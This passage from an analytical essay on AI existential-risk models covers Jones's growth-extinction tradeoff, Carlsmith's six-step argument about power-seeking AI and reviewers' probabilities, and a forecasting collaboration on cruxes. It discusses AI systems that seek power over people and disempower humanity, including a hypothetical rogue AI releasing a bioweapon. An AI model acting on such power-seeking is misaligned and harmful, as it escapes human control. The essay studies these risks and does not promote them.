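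A critic thought the defaults were too conservative and that many visitors would adopt them anyway. The critic also objected that the model lets a project change the risk for only a few decades, while building a safe superintelligence might lower it permanently. A developer suggested that users could work around this by setting a very low risk after the next century and treating the project as a small increase in the chance of reaching that point. The developer conceded the point about defaults and said the team had hoped to provide authoritative ones but had found this harder than expected. One option was to let users switch between sets of defaults from people with different views, much as Denkenberger and Sandberg's readers can compare two sets of inputs.

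### Forty years of AI or four and a half

One of the economists who gave feedback on GATE has built a model of growth and extinction that is simple enough to check by hand. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagined an AI that makes everyone richer but could kill everyone. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and the yearly chance of extinction is δ. After T years society turns the AI off, and consumption stays where it is. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones treats all the growth and all the risk as arriving at once. Expected welfare is then proportional to:

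e^(−δT) × u(c), where c = c₀ × e^(gT)

The first factor is the chance of surviving, c₀ is consumption today, and u(c) is the wellbeing that a person gets from consuming c each year. Running the AI a little longer costs δ × u(c), because everyone might lose everything. It gains g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the cost equals the gain, which gives the rule:

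u(c) / (c × u′(c)) = g / δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In American estimates, a 40-year-old's life is worth about $10 million. Spread over 40 remaining years, that is $250,000 a year, or about 6 times average consumption. With growth of 10% and an extinction risk of 1% a year, the right side is 10. Society should therefore run the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption, up from 6.

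How rich that is depends on γ, the risk-aversion parameter, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, economists call the function *log utility*, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. Measuring consumption in multiples of today's level:

- With log utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c, and a year of life is also worth 6 + ln c. This reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so consumption must rise 55-fold. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, with a 33% chance of extinction.
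- With γ at 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and a year of life is worth 7c − 1. This reaches 10 when c = 11/7, so consumption must rise by 57%. That takes 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

Both cases use the same forecasts of growth and danger, so the difference comes entirely from how much good it is assumed to do to make rich people richer.

Jones chose the 1% risk for illustration and also tried 2%. The same rule gives answers for other values:

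| Yearly extinction risk | Years of AI with log utility | Years of AI with γ at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 140 | 11 |
| 1% | 40 | 4.5 |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| 2% | 0 | 0 |

At 2%, g/δ is only 5, and a year of life is already worth more than that, so society should never turn the AI on. A small change in a forecast can therefore matter as much as the choice of γ.

It's also debatable whether γ is purely a matter of values. Economists can estimate it from the risks people take with their own money. *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a post by an outside reader, cites a measured value of about 1.5, which would give 8 years at a 1% risk. But data on how people invest their savings can't show how much risk a government should accept on everyone's behalf. In a set of slides, Jones (2025) raised the related question of whether entrepreneurs are simply less risk averse than other people.

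People who use the same γ may still disagree because their incomes differ. With γ at 2 and a 1% risk, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would want about 11 years of AI, because extra consumption benefits a poorer person more.

Jones's model has no setting for readers who think extinction is much worse than the sum of the individual deaths. It treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is much worse, and Jones acknowledges that their view could justify more caution.

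### What if AI also saves lives?

In a second model by Jones, society either adopts AI and faces a one-time risk of extinction, or never adopts it and keeps growing at 2% a year. The model gives the highest risk worth accepting, which is 4.9% if γ is 2 and AI raises growth to 10%.

With γ at 2, even infinite wealth would justify only a limited extinction risk, because wellbeing is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If the only alternative were today's standard of living, society should accept a risk of up to 1 in 7, or 14%, for infinite consumption. But ordinary growth would bring people closer to 7 anyway, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%. Log utility has no such ceiling, so any risk short of certain extinction would be acceptable. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing and takes it as a reason to prefer a higher γ.

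Longer lives raise the acceptable risk much more than extra wealth does. With 10% growth, the acceptable risk rises from 4.9% to 29% if AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%. Whether AI lowers death rates is mostly a factual dispute, because medical researchers can look for evidence.

The answer to that factual question can even reverse the effect of a moral one. Jones compared ordinary discounting of the future with a version that gives later generations much more weight. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, the highest acceptable risks are:

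| | AI does not change death rates | AI halves death rates |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discounting | 7.1% | 30% |
| More weight on later generations | 3.1% | 91% |

If AI only makes people richer, caring more about the future (a lower discount rate) is a reason for caution, because extinction would destroy more of what matters. But if AI also halves death rates, the same concern favours taking the risk, because every later generation lives longer and the population grows faster. People who debate the discount rate without first discussing AI's effect on death rates could therefore be wrong about whether a lower rate favours caution.

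### Outsiders rebuild the model

Jones's critics have changed the equations as well as the inputs. The outside reader who cited the lower γ questioned why AI would change death rates but not birth rates, and published the code in a shared notebook. The notebook lets AI raise population growth from 1% to 2% a year and compares several ways of valuing a larger population. Its version of Jones's original model gives an acceptable risk of 30%. In the new model, the acceptable risk is 52% if twice as many people are twice as good, 36% if each doubling of the population adds the same amount of value, and 8% with a more cautious formula. These last three figures use the same factual assumptions and differ only in the moral judgment about how to value extra people.

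Another extension, a forum post also called *The AI Dilemma*, adds economic growth without AI. Jones's first model assumes no growth once the AI is off, which makes turning it off look worse than it would be. With ordinary growth of 2%, the best length of time to run the AI fell from 37 years to 15 in a case close to log utility. In another case it fell to zero. Economies grew before AI, so evidence supports this objection, and it weakens the most striking number in Jones's paper.

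The post also asked whether society should pause first to make AI safer. In August 2025 its author added a note that the code for finding the best length of pause had stopped at the best of the nearby lengths (a local optimum) instead of finding the best overall. The corrected results favour a pause in some cases where the original results favoured none.

No public interactive tool seems to cover Jones's tradeoff between growth and extinction, so readers who want to change its assumptions need the formulas or someone's code. Some slider tools cover one side of it. The calculator that accompanies *I measured existential AI risk to see if it's real* multiplies a user's assumptions to estimate the chance of disaster but leaves out any benefits. The *Technology Future Index* projects the effects of faster technology and, according to its introduction, "pushes back on the doomer stories". Users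 of either tool can enter their sincere opinions and still see mainly the side its developer wanted to show.

### Which disagreements can evidence settle?

Readers can test whether an input involves values by asking whether two people who agreed on all the facts would still enter different numbers. By this test, the yearly chance of nuclear war is a factual input, while the weight given to future generations is a value. Some inputs mix the two. The moral weight of a shrimp depends partly on whether shrimp are conscious, which is a factual question, and partly on how much a conscious shrimp matters. One user might stop counting after 1,000 years because nobody can predict what happens later, and another because people born then seem to matter less. The model records the same number for both, although evidence could change only the first user's setting.

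Rethink Priorities later started a fund that spreads donations across causes. *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund* discusses the moral assumptions separately from the empirical difficulties. A commenter on the post still worried about who would make the judgements. They said that half of the research team had been strong advocates for animal welfare, and argued that a team's existing opinions matter more when a project rests on many assumptions.

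A moral premise can largely determine a model's answer before anyone enters a number. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people alive now and finds that even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In an invented example, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and would have 400 with it. If only those years count, launching is worth any risk of catastrophe below 90%. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the paper objected that this choice of ethics "trivially overdetermines the answer". That slightly overstates the problem, since the best time to launch also depends on how fast safety research reduces the risk. But someone who cares about future generations could accept all of Bostrom's forecasts and still reject the conclusion.

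An input can be factual even if no one can measure it soon. Denkenberger and Sandberg disagree about a fact, the long-term damage from a food shock, but it could take centuries to find out who is right. The yearly risk of extinction from AI is also factual, and no one can estimate it from past extinctions.

But people can sometimes agree on a decision without resolving their moral differences. Suppose one person uses log utility and thinks the extinction risk is 1% a year, while another uses a γ of 2 and thinks it is 2%. By Jones's rule, the first wants 40 years of AI and the second wants none. If the first person comes to accept the 2% estimate, both want none, although they still disagree about γ. If the second person accepts the 1% estimate instead, the first still wants 40 years and the second wants 4.5, and no further evidence about the risk will close that gap. With Jones's value of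 life and 10% growth, both want none if they agree that the risk is above about 1.7% a year, so they don't need to settle their disagreement about γ.

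## What happens when people fill in the same chain of conditional probabilities?

Denkenberger and Sandberg entered two sets of values in one model so that readers could compare them. Many more people have entered their own values for an argument about AI systems that seek power, by Joe Carlsmith, a researcher at Open Philanthropy. Twelve reviewers and 21 superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) assigned probabilities to its steps. The reviewers' overall probabilities range from about one in five million to more than 77%.

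### Carlsmith's six steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) starts from the idea that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI system that plans ahead and has goals its developers didn't intend might therefore try to gain and keep power over people.

The argument concerns what Carlsmith calls APS systems, which have three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using models of the world. And those models are accurate enough to show what the system could achieve by gaining power over people. Each probability below assumes that all the earlier steps have happened:

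| Step | What has to happen by 2070 | Carlsmith's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. High-impact failures | Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
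| 5. Disempowerment | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| 6. Catastrophe | The loss of power is an existential catastrophe, meaning it drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilisation | 95% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. Carlsmith would add one or two percentage points for scenarios that don't fit all six steps. He warned readers not to rely heavily on the numbers. When he tried low and high values for the steps, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood.

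In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10% but gave no new values for the steps. Raising step 3 to 80% would double the original total and would mean he was more pessimistic about safety research. Raising step 5 to 80% would also double it, but would mean he was more pessimistic about how well society contains AI that has already done serious damage. Readers can't tell from the new total which of these views changed, if either did.

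### What the reviewers entered

Open Philanthropy invited reviews of the draft, and Carlsmith (2021), in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, published them with a table of the reviewers' probabilities. He added two more reviews in 2022 and 2023. These are the values, in percent, from everyone who gave definite figures for at least five of the six steps:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Stated total |
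|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Ben Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
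| Anonymous engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| David Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

Nate Soares of MIRI used a three-step version and got 77%, which he thought was too low. An anonymous computer scientist skipped a step, gave only limits, such as "more than 80%", for most of the others, and put the overall probability below 0.001%.

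Thorstad's values for steps 3 and 5 are far from everyone else's. Among the others in the table, the highest value is about nine times the lowest on steps 1 and 4, about five times on steps 3 and 5, and just under two times on steps 2 and 6.

Some of the spread may come from people reading the steps differently. Carlsmith admitted that the wording was too loose for a prediction market, and that people who disagree about a step may be interpreting it differently. One reader of the table had to guess that "timelines" meant 2070 and asked for the exact questions to appear beside the numbers.

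If APS systems arrive soon, everyone's probability for step 1 becomes 100%. Carlsmith's original total would then rise only three points, to 8%, but Wallace's would rise from 2% to about 17%, higher than Levinstein's or Nanda's updated totals. Wallace looks like one of the less worried reviewers mostly because he expected APS systems to take a long time. Aschenbrenner's total would rise only to 2%, so his optimism comes from his estimates for the other steps.

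### How much of the gap each step explains

Suppose a second person agrees with Carlsmith except on steps 3, 4 and 5, and gives them 90%, 80% and 80%. That person's total is 28%, compared with Carlsmith's 5%. Changing Carlsmith's values to theirs one at a time shows how much each step adds to the total, but the amount depends on the order. Changing step 3 first adds about 6 percentage points, while changing it last adds about 16.

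Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition. If p and q are the two people's values for a step, and P and Q are their totals:

share of the gap = ln(q / p) / ln(Q / P)

On a log scale, step 3 accounts for ln(0.9/0.4) / ln(0.285/0.051), or about 47%, of the gap between the two people's overall estimates. Step 4 accounts for 12% and step 5 for a little over 40%, so these two people should probably spend little time on step 4.

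The same calculation works for real pairs of reviewers, using the product of each person's values as the total:

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and Carlsmith | 0% | 7% | 36% | 18% | 39% | 0% |
| Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner | 25% | 3% | 14% | 7% | 35% | 15% |
| Carlsmith and Thorstad | −1% | 11% | 48% | 6% | 35% | 0% |

(The negative share means that Thorstad was slightly more worried than Carlsmith on that step.)

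Step 5 accounts for more than a third of the gap in every pair. It is the probability that AI that has already done a trillion dollars of damage would go on to take power from everyone. A trillion dollars is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, so people would still have plenty of opportunity to regain control between steps 4 and 5.

One drawback of the shares is that a drop from 1% to 0.1% counts as much as a drop from 100% to 10%, though the smaller drop may not change what anyone would do. Most of the gap between Carlsmith and Thorstad is between very low totals like these. If Thorstad accepted Carlsmith's value for step 3 and changed nothing else, his total would still be below 0.01%.

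A large share also doesn't make a step a good crux if nobody can find evidence about it.

### Equal totals for opposite reasons

Someone who gives the six steps 95%, 95%, 90%, 90%, 7% and 100% also gets a total of 5%. This person is almost sure that power-seeking AI will do enormous damage and almost as sure that people will contain it. Carlsmith and this person would seem to agree if they compared only their totals. If both learned that people could not contain such AI, step 5 would become certain, and Carlsmith's total would rise to 13% and the other person's to 73%.

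In the table, Wallace and the anonymous engineer both reach a final estimate of 2%, but for different reasons. Wallace puts APS systems by 2070 at 10% and high-impact failures at 95%, while the engineer puts them at 90% and 10%. Wallace expected the technology to come late. The engineer expected it by 2070 but thought that warning signs and corrections would prevent the worst failures. The early arrival of APS systems would therefore alarm Wallace much more than the engineer, and the reverse is true of a trillion-dollar accident.

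### Where the superforecasters disagreed

The forecasting company Good Judgment later put the same questions to 21 superforecasters, with funding from Open Philanthropy. The forecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and made their final updates in May 2023. Their median values for the six steps were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%, and their median overall probability was 1%.

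Respondents gave the first three steps a higher combined probability than Carlsmith did, 42% using their medians compared with 21% using his values. They gave the last three a much lower one, 0.5% compared with his 25%. Persuading them that alignment is hard, which is step 3, would therefore raise their total very little, because even certainty on that step would not double it.

The forecasters also gave only 40% to the last step, that losing power permanently would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith regards this as largely a matter of philosophy and ethics, so he saw less reason to defer to them.

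The comparison didn't bring the two sides much closer. Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters because their written arguments had mostly not persuaded him, he was unsure how much to trust their skill on such long-range questions, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people were less worried than he was.

### Do long chains give low totals?

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each a 50% chance and put Trump's chance of winning the nomination at about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, his chance of passing the remaining two was 25% by Silver's method, while prediction market prices implied 74%.

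Yudkowsky, in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, used this case to criticise the whole style of reasoning. (Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the institute now called MIRI.) He listed three mistakes:

- People estimate a late stage as things look today, not as they would look if all the earlier stages had already happened.
- They leave out other routes to the same outcome.
- They avoid extreme probabilities, so anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into more stages.

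The last point is the most worrying for a public model, because a sceptic can get a low total by adding steps, even when readers enter sincere estimates. Pessimists can use the same trick. If they list six independent routes to catastrophe and persuade a reader to give each one 10%, the combined probability is about 47%.

Some readers objected to calling this a fallacy, because multiplying conditional probabilities is correct mathematics. One recalled that the top forecasters in the Good Judgment Project did it all the time. The example Yudkowsky considered worst was Jeff Kaufman's long chain about cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, treated the list of mistakes as a description of bad predictive modelling, and other readers doubted that his chain contained them.

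One of them did find a likely case of the first mistake. Kaufman's numbers gave about a 3% chance that freezing a person and keeping them frozen would go well. If that happened, cryonics would probably have become large and successful, which would also make it more likely that someone had worked out how to revive people. The later probabilities should therefore be higher than they seem today, and few people can make that adjustment for about 30 steps in a row.

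An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful about AI, and each of six steps towards catastrophe has a 90% chance in the careless world and a 10% chance in the careful one. Seen from today, each step has a 50% chance, and multiplying the six gives 1.6%. The correct probability of catastrophe is 27%, nearly all of it from the careless world, where the chance of all six steps is 0.9⁶, or 53%. Someone who conditioned each step on the earlier ones would put the second at 82%, the third at 89% and the later ones at almost 90%, because each step that happens is further evidence that the world is careless.

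### Soares's test of the chain

Soares applied the objection to Carlsmith's 5% estimate in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. A person who tries to look reasonably uncertain about every step will give each about 50%, which produces 1.6% over six steps and 12.5% over three. Carlsmith's estimate lies between these figures, and Soares feared that it mostly reflected the form of the argument.

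Carlsmith had anticipated some of this and included a three-step version with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This is weak evidence against the objection, because he deliberately kept his probabilities consistent across the versions.

Soares's own numbers are a better test. He got 77% from the three steps and 69% when he quickly filled in all six, so doubling the number of steps lowered his estimate by 8 points, even though he knew about the problem. Kokotajlo's six values multiply to 44%, well below the 65% he gave as his total, though he did not have to base that total on the chain alone.

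So a longer chain probably lowers the total somewhat. But length can't explain why Carlsmith gets 5% and Soares 77%, since both used the same three steps. The timing of APS systems accounts for about a tenth of that gap, alignment difficulty for 35%, and the last step, whether misaligned systems would cause a catastrophe, for 55%.

In other models, people's inputs have produced more extreme results than they believed. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, superforecasters' inputs to Ajeya Cotra's compute model implied earlier dates for transformative AI than the forecasters expected.

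### Three ways to repair the chain

The obvious fix is to estimate each step's probability on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Carlsmith agreed with Soares that later steps should become more certain if one underlying cause drives them all, and he was considering revising step 5 because AI able to do a trillion dollars of damage may well be able to do much more. But he doubted that every step shares a cause, since how hard alignment is has no clear connection with how soon APS systems arrive or how competently governments respond.

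Carlsmith also argued that some events do need several unlikely things to happen. His example was winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark eats you. Where one factor links the steps, he would rather make that factor its own step. Silver's chain, for instance, could have started with whether Trump was an unusually effective campaigner.

A second repair adds the routes that the chain leaves out. If C is the total from the chain and r is the chance of catastrophe when at least one step fails, the full risk is:

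C + (1 − C) × r

The one or two percentage points Carlsmith added for scenarios outside the chain imply an r of 1% to 2%. These scenarios include companies deploying dangerous AI by accident, and people building it out of curiosity without any strong incentive. He didn't think such cases made up more than half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Lifland gave 30% for the chain and 35% to 40% for any existential catastrophe involving AI, which implies an r of 7% to 14%. With Carlsmith's 5% for the chain, r would have to be about 76% to reach Soares's total, so extra routes alone won't reconcile their estimates.

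The third repair restates the chain in terms of survival. Carlsmith had tried this by reversing each step, so that "it will be much harder to build safe systems" became "it won't be". He got a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Soares pointed out that this doesn't test anything, because the arithmetic is the same. Humanity still survives if any one of the six good things happens, so someone who gives each a 50% chance gets a 98% chance of survival.

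Soares thought a proper test would make survival depend on several things going right together. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that is fairly easy, and researchers who take it seriously and competently. If those have probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, humanity has only a 22.5% chance of surviving to 2070. (Soares said these weren't his own numbers.)

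Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive without all three. A less competent field could still solve an easy problem, for example. If s is the chance of surviving when at least one of the three is missing, the chance of survival becomes:

22.5% + 77.5% × s

The probability of survival matches Carlsmith's 95% if s is about 94%, but is only 61% if s is 50%. People can then debate how well humanity copes when something important goes wrong, which is more useful than debating framing.

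### What Soares and Carlsmith found by talking

Soares and Carlsmith got further on that disagreement in written comments than with numbers. Soares expected society to waste any warning. He cited the coronavirus, which did about $10 trillion of damage, and predicted that it wouldn't lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, but countered with Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters but still turned people against nuclear power.

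Carlsmith then described an accident in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and releases a biological weapon that kills 50 million people, and governments stop it only by shutting down the internet and destroying many computers. He expected such an accident to cause research bans and perhaps threats of war against countries that kept building large computing clusters. Soares agreed that it might be enough to change society's course, but he didn't expect it to happen, because an AI able to do that much harm would probably be able to kill everyone.

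The disagreement between Carlsmith and Soares had narrowed from how society responds to warnings to how wide the range of capability is between AI that can do a trillion dollars of damage and AI that nobody can stop. A serious but contained accident would be evidence for Carlsmith's wider range. The absence of one would be harder to interpret, since it could result from good safety work or from a range as narrow as Soares believes.

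Soares and Carlsmith made less progress in agreeing on a test. On timing, Soares summed up his position as "wanna bet?" Carlsmith was open to betting but wanted to work out his own view first. He also suggested turning their different opinions of the world's competence into specific predictions, such as what a company would do if it saw its AI drawing up plans to kill people.

### Mixing everyone's answers

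A spread of opinions can also be used as input to a simulation. Alex Bates, a health economist, did this in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, which he posted on a forum as Froolow for an essay contest run by the Future Fund, a grantmaker. He looked for published models that gave probabilities for each step and found eleven, which were Carlsmith's and ten reviewers' versions of it. He then put similar questions to 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves experts. He assumed that someone would eventually build advanced AI.

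Multiplying the average answers gave a risk of 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each using a randomly chosen respondent's answer to each question. The risk was below 3% in just over half of them. A single low answer makes the product low, and high answers can't make up for it because a probability can't exceed 100%. Bates put 1.6% in his headline and concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

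Bates's 1.6% depends on how he averaged the simulations. He took the geometric mean of the odds, which gives low values much more influence than an ordinary average does. If there are two equally likely worlds, one with a 0.1% risk and one with a 30% risk, the ordinary average is 15%, which is the right number for someone who has to bet without knowing which world they are in. The geometric mean of the odds gives 2%. This method is a respectable way to combine forecasts from equally informed people, but a commenter who worked at the Future Fund's parent foundation asked what would justify using it across possible worlds. By the ordinary average, Bates's simulations came out close to the 15% that the Future Fund had suggested, so they didn't make the risk negligible for anyone who uses that average.

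Mixing respondents' answers also creates opinions that nobody holds. For example, the method could multiply Wallace's 10% for timelines by the anonymous engineer's 10% for high-impact failures, which gives 1%, or multiply their high answers to the same two questions, 90% and 95%, which gives 86%. Each person's own pair gives about 9%. Bates acknowledged that the method breaks down when answers are linked like this.

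Two of his other findings hold up better. First, respondents' direct estimates of the total roughly matched the products of their steps, which suggests that the multiple-stage problem wasn't severe in this group. Second, experts and non-experts differed substantially on only one step, whether misbehaving AI would go on to disempower humanity. Experts put the chance of failing to contain it at about three in four, and non-experts at about one in two. That step accounted for almost all of the difference between the two groups' totals, and for much of the difference between Carlsmith and several of his reviewers.

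### A chain that reached 0.4%

The multiple-stage objection matters most for very low totals. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, put the chance at 0.4%. They entered the paper in an Open Philanthropy contest, which defined transformative AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. This strict definition excludes both superhuman systems that cost too much to run and cheap systems that are bad at some kinds of work.

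Allyn-Feuer and Sanders divided the path into software, hardware and sociopolitical steps. They gave each step a probability between 16% and 95%, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. A critic who disputes only one step can raise the forecast to at most 2.5%, by treating the least likely step as certain.

That could mean that the conclusion is robust, or that moderate doubts at each step multiply too easily into a low total. In a chain of ten steps, an average of 58% a step produces 0.4%, while reaching 50% takes an average of 93%, which would make a critic sound very confident about every step. The steps may also share a cause. AI that greatly speeds up research would help with algorithms, chips and costs at the same time, so success at the software steps should raise the hardware estimates too.

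More recent forecasts give earlier dates, which make the 0.4% total harder to defend. Suppose a reader now sees a 35% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2030. To keep the 0.4%, that reader must believe that such AI would then have only about a 1% chance of meeting the contest's definition by 2043. The definition also requires physical work and low costs, so that figure is debatable, but 13 years is a long time for such AI to improve robots and chips.

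### Rival structures

Lifland thought Carlsmith had built his chain around the wrong question, which led him and his reviewers to underestimate the risk. The chain describes how humanity might avoid a catastrophe by 2070, but Lifland would rather ask how humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe has become extremely unlikely. If many groups can build dangerous AI, containing the first dangerous system isn't enough to reach that state, because another could follow.

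In a later essay, his second, Bates changed the model's structure to allow for uncertainty about whether researchers solve alignment before or after dangerous AI arrives. This reduced the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI by about a third, without making anyone more optimistic about the individual steps.

Even sympathetic researchers rearrange Carlsmith's steps when they use them. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) organises its evidence around claims close to his and includes a table that matches the two lists. But it treats situational awareness (an AI system knowing that it is an AI and whether it is in training or in use) as a separate precondition. Because the claims differ, someone who has assigned probabilities to Carlsmith's six steps can't simply reuse those probabilities for the paper's list.

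The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project maps how hypotheses from different camps connect and which conclusions depend on which assumptions. It built on a 2019 diagram by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah of the main disagreements about AI risk. A first software version of the map can also hold probabilities. A single node can affect several outcomes, so a user could make the speed of takeoff influence both the quality of warnings and the chance of containing a failure. In Carlsmith's chain, the user has to account for such shared influences mentally at every step.

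Bates expected the project to produce much better estimates than his survey had. But a map like this requires more input from its users. Carlsmith's reviewers had to supply only six numbers, and some still left steps blank or interpreted them differently. When several hypotheses affect one outcome, users have to estimate its probability for every combination of those hypotheses. Four yes-or-no hypotheses require 16 estimates, many for situations the user has never thought about.

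## Did people who disagree about AI risk converge when they searched for cruxes together?

Carlsmith's reviewers filled in his chain separately. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views for an eight-week *adversarial collaboration*, a joint study in which opponents agree on what evidence would change their minds. The institute asked them to look for cruxes about existential catastrophe from AI, mainly questions that would have an answer by 2030.

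The two camps barely converged. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that the median forecast of a catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the 11 sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among the 11 concerned participants. The starting figures match the ones Lohn cites. Participants also recorded how dozens of possible events would change their forecasts, so we can see where they disagreed and why discussion did so little to resolve the disagreement.

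### An earlier attempt at persuasion

The institute had already tried to get experts and forecasters to persuade each other. Hadshar describes its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion between June and October 2022. By the end, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group had changed the other's views much, although the institute rewarded people for sharing persuasive arguments.

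Readers had several explanations. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted that people could absorb the case for worrying about AI in a couple of months while also discussing a dozen other topics. One participant hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said people commented less as the tournament went on. The institute designed the 2023 project partly to test these complaints, so it made the project smaller, limited it to AI and included people who could argue the concerned side well.

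### Eight weeks of arguing

The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their reasons well. For the concerned group, the institute started with recommendations from Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and then looked more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

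Everyone forecast the same event, an existential catastrophe. This meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. A disaster that killed 99% of people would not count if the survivors rebuilt.

The sceptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive and questioned specialists in AI risk in three one-hour sessions. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other camp, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The institute's staff moderated about 35 of these calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

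Staff and participants came up with about 250 ideas for cruxes. The staff turned the best into 33 questions that took about ten minutes each to forecast and four that took about an hour. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of a catastrophe if it was. The institute then used their forecasts to calculate the implied chance of a catastrophe if the answer was no.

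### Who moved, and why

| | Median at the start | Range | Median at the end | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 4% to 65% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.0000001% to 3% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

The project itself caused little of the narrowing. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six were reacting to the release of GPT-4 and to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously than these participants had expected. One of the three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason. A fourth participant had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, a fifth now thought an AI takeover might stop short of an existential catastrophe, and the sixth gave no reason. Among the sceptics, five raised their forecasts on reflection and four lowered them.

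Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement. In a final survey, participants listed the best arguments on each side, and each camp's summary of its opponents' arguments largely matched what the opponents had written. For example, both camps listed the difficulty of killing everyone as a reason for optimism and the difficulty of aligning AI as a reason for worry. Some participants still felt misunderstood, and listing an argument is easier than appreciating its strength. But it would be surprising if people who could summarize each other's arguments this well were more than 150-fold apart simply because they hadn't heard them.

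The extreme definition of catastrophe doesn't explain much of the gap either. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the medians were 32% and 1%.

Adversarial collaborations on other subjects often end without agreement too. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Several of those scholars had new studies of their own to react to, while the 22 forecasters had mostly each other's arguments and could not find out what AI would do by 2030 by discussing it.

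### What is a question worth?

Rosenberg and colleagues needed a way to compare cruxes, so they calculated each question's *value of information*, which is how much a person should expect the answer to change their forecast. The calculation relies on the law of total probability. Let u be a person's forecast today, p their probability of a yes, y their forecast after a yes and n their forecast after a no:

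u = p × y + (1 − p) × n

In the report's example, a concerned participant has a forecast of 25%, and a question has a 20% chance of being answered yes. If a yes would lower the forecast to 6.2%, a no must raise it to (25% − 0.2 × 6.2%) / 0.8, or 29.7%, because the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, must average 25%.

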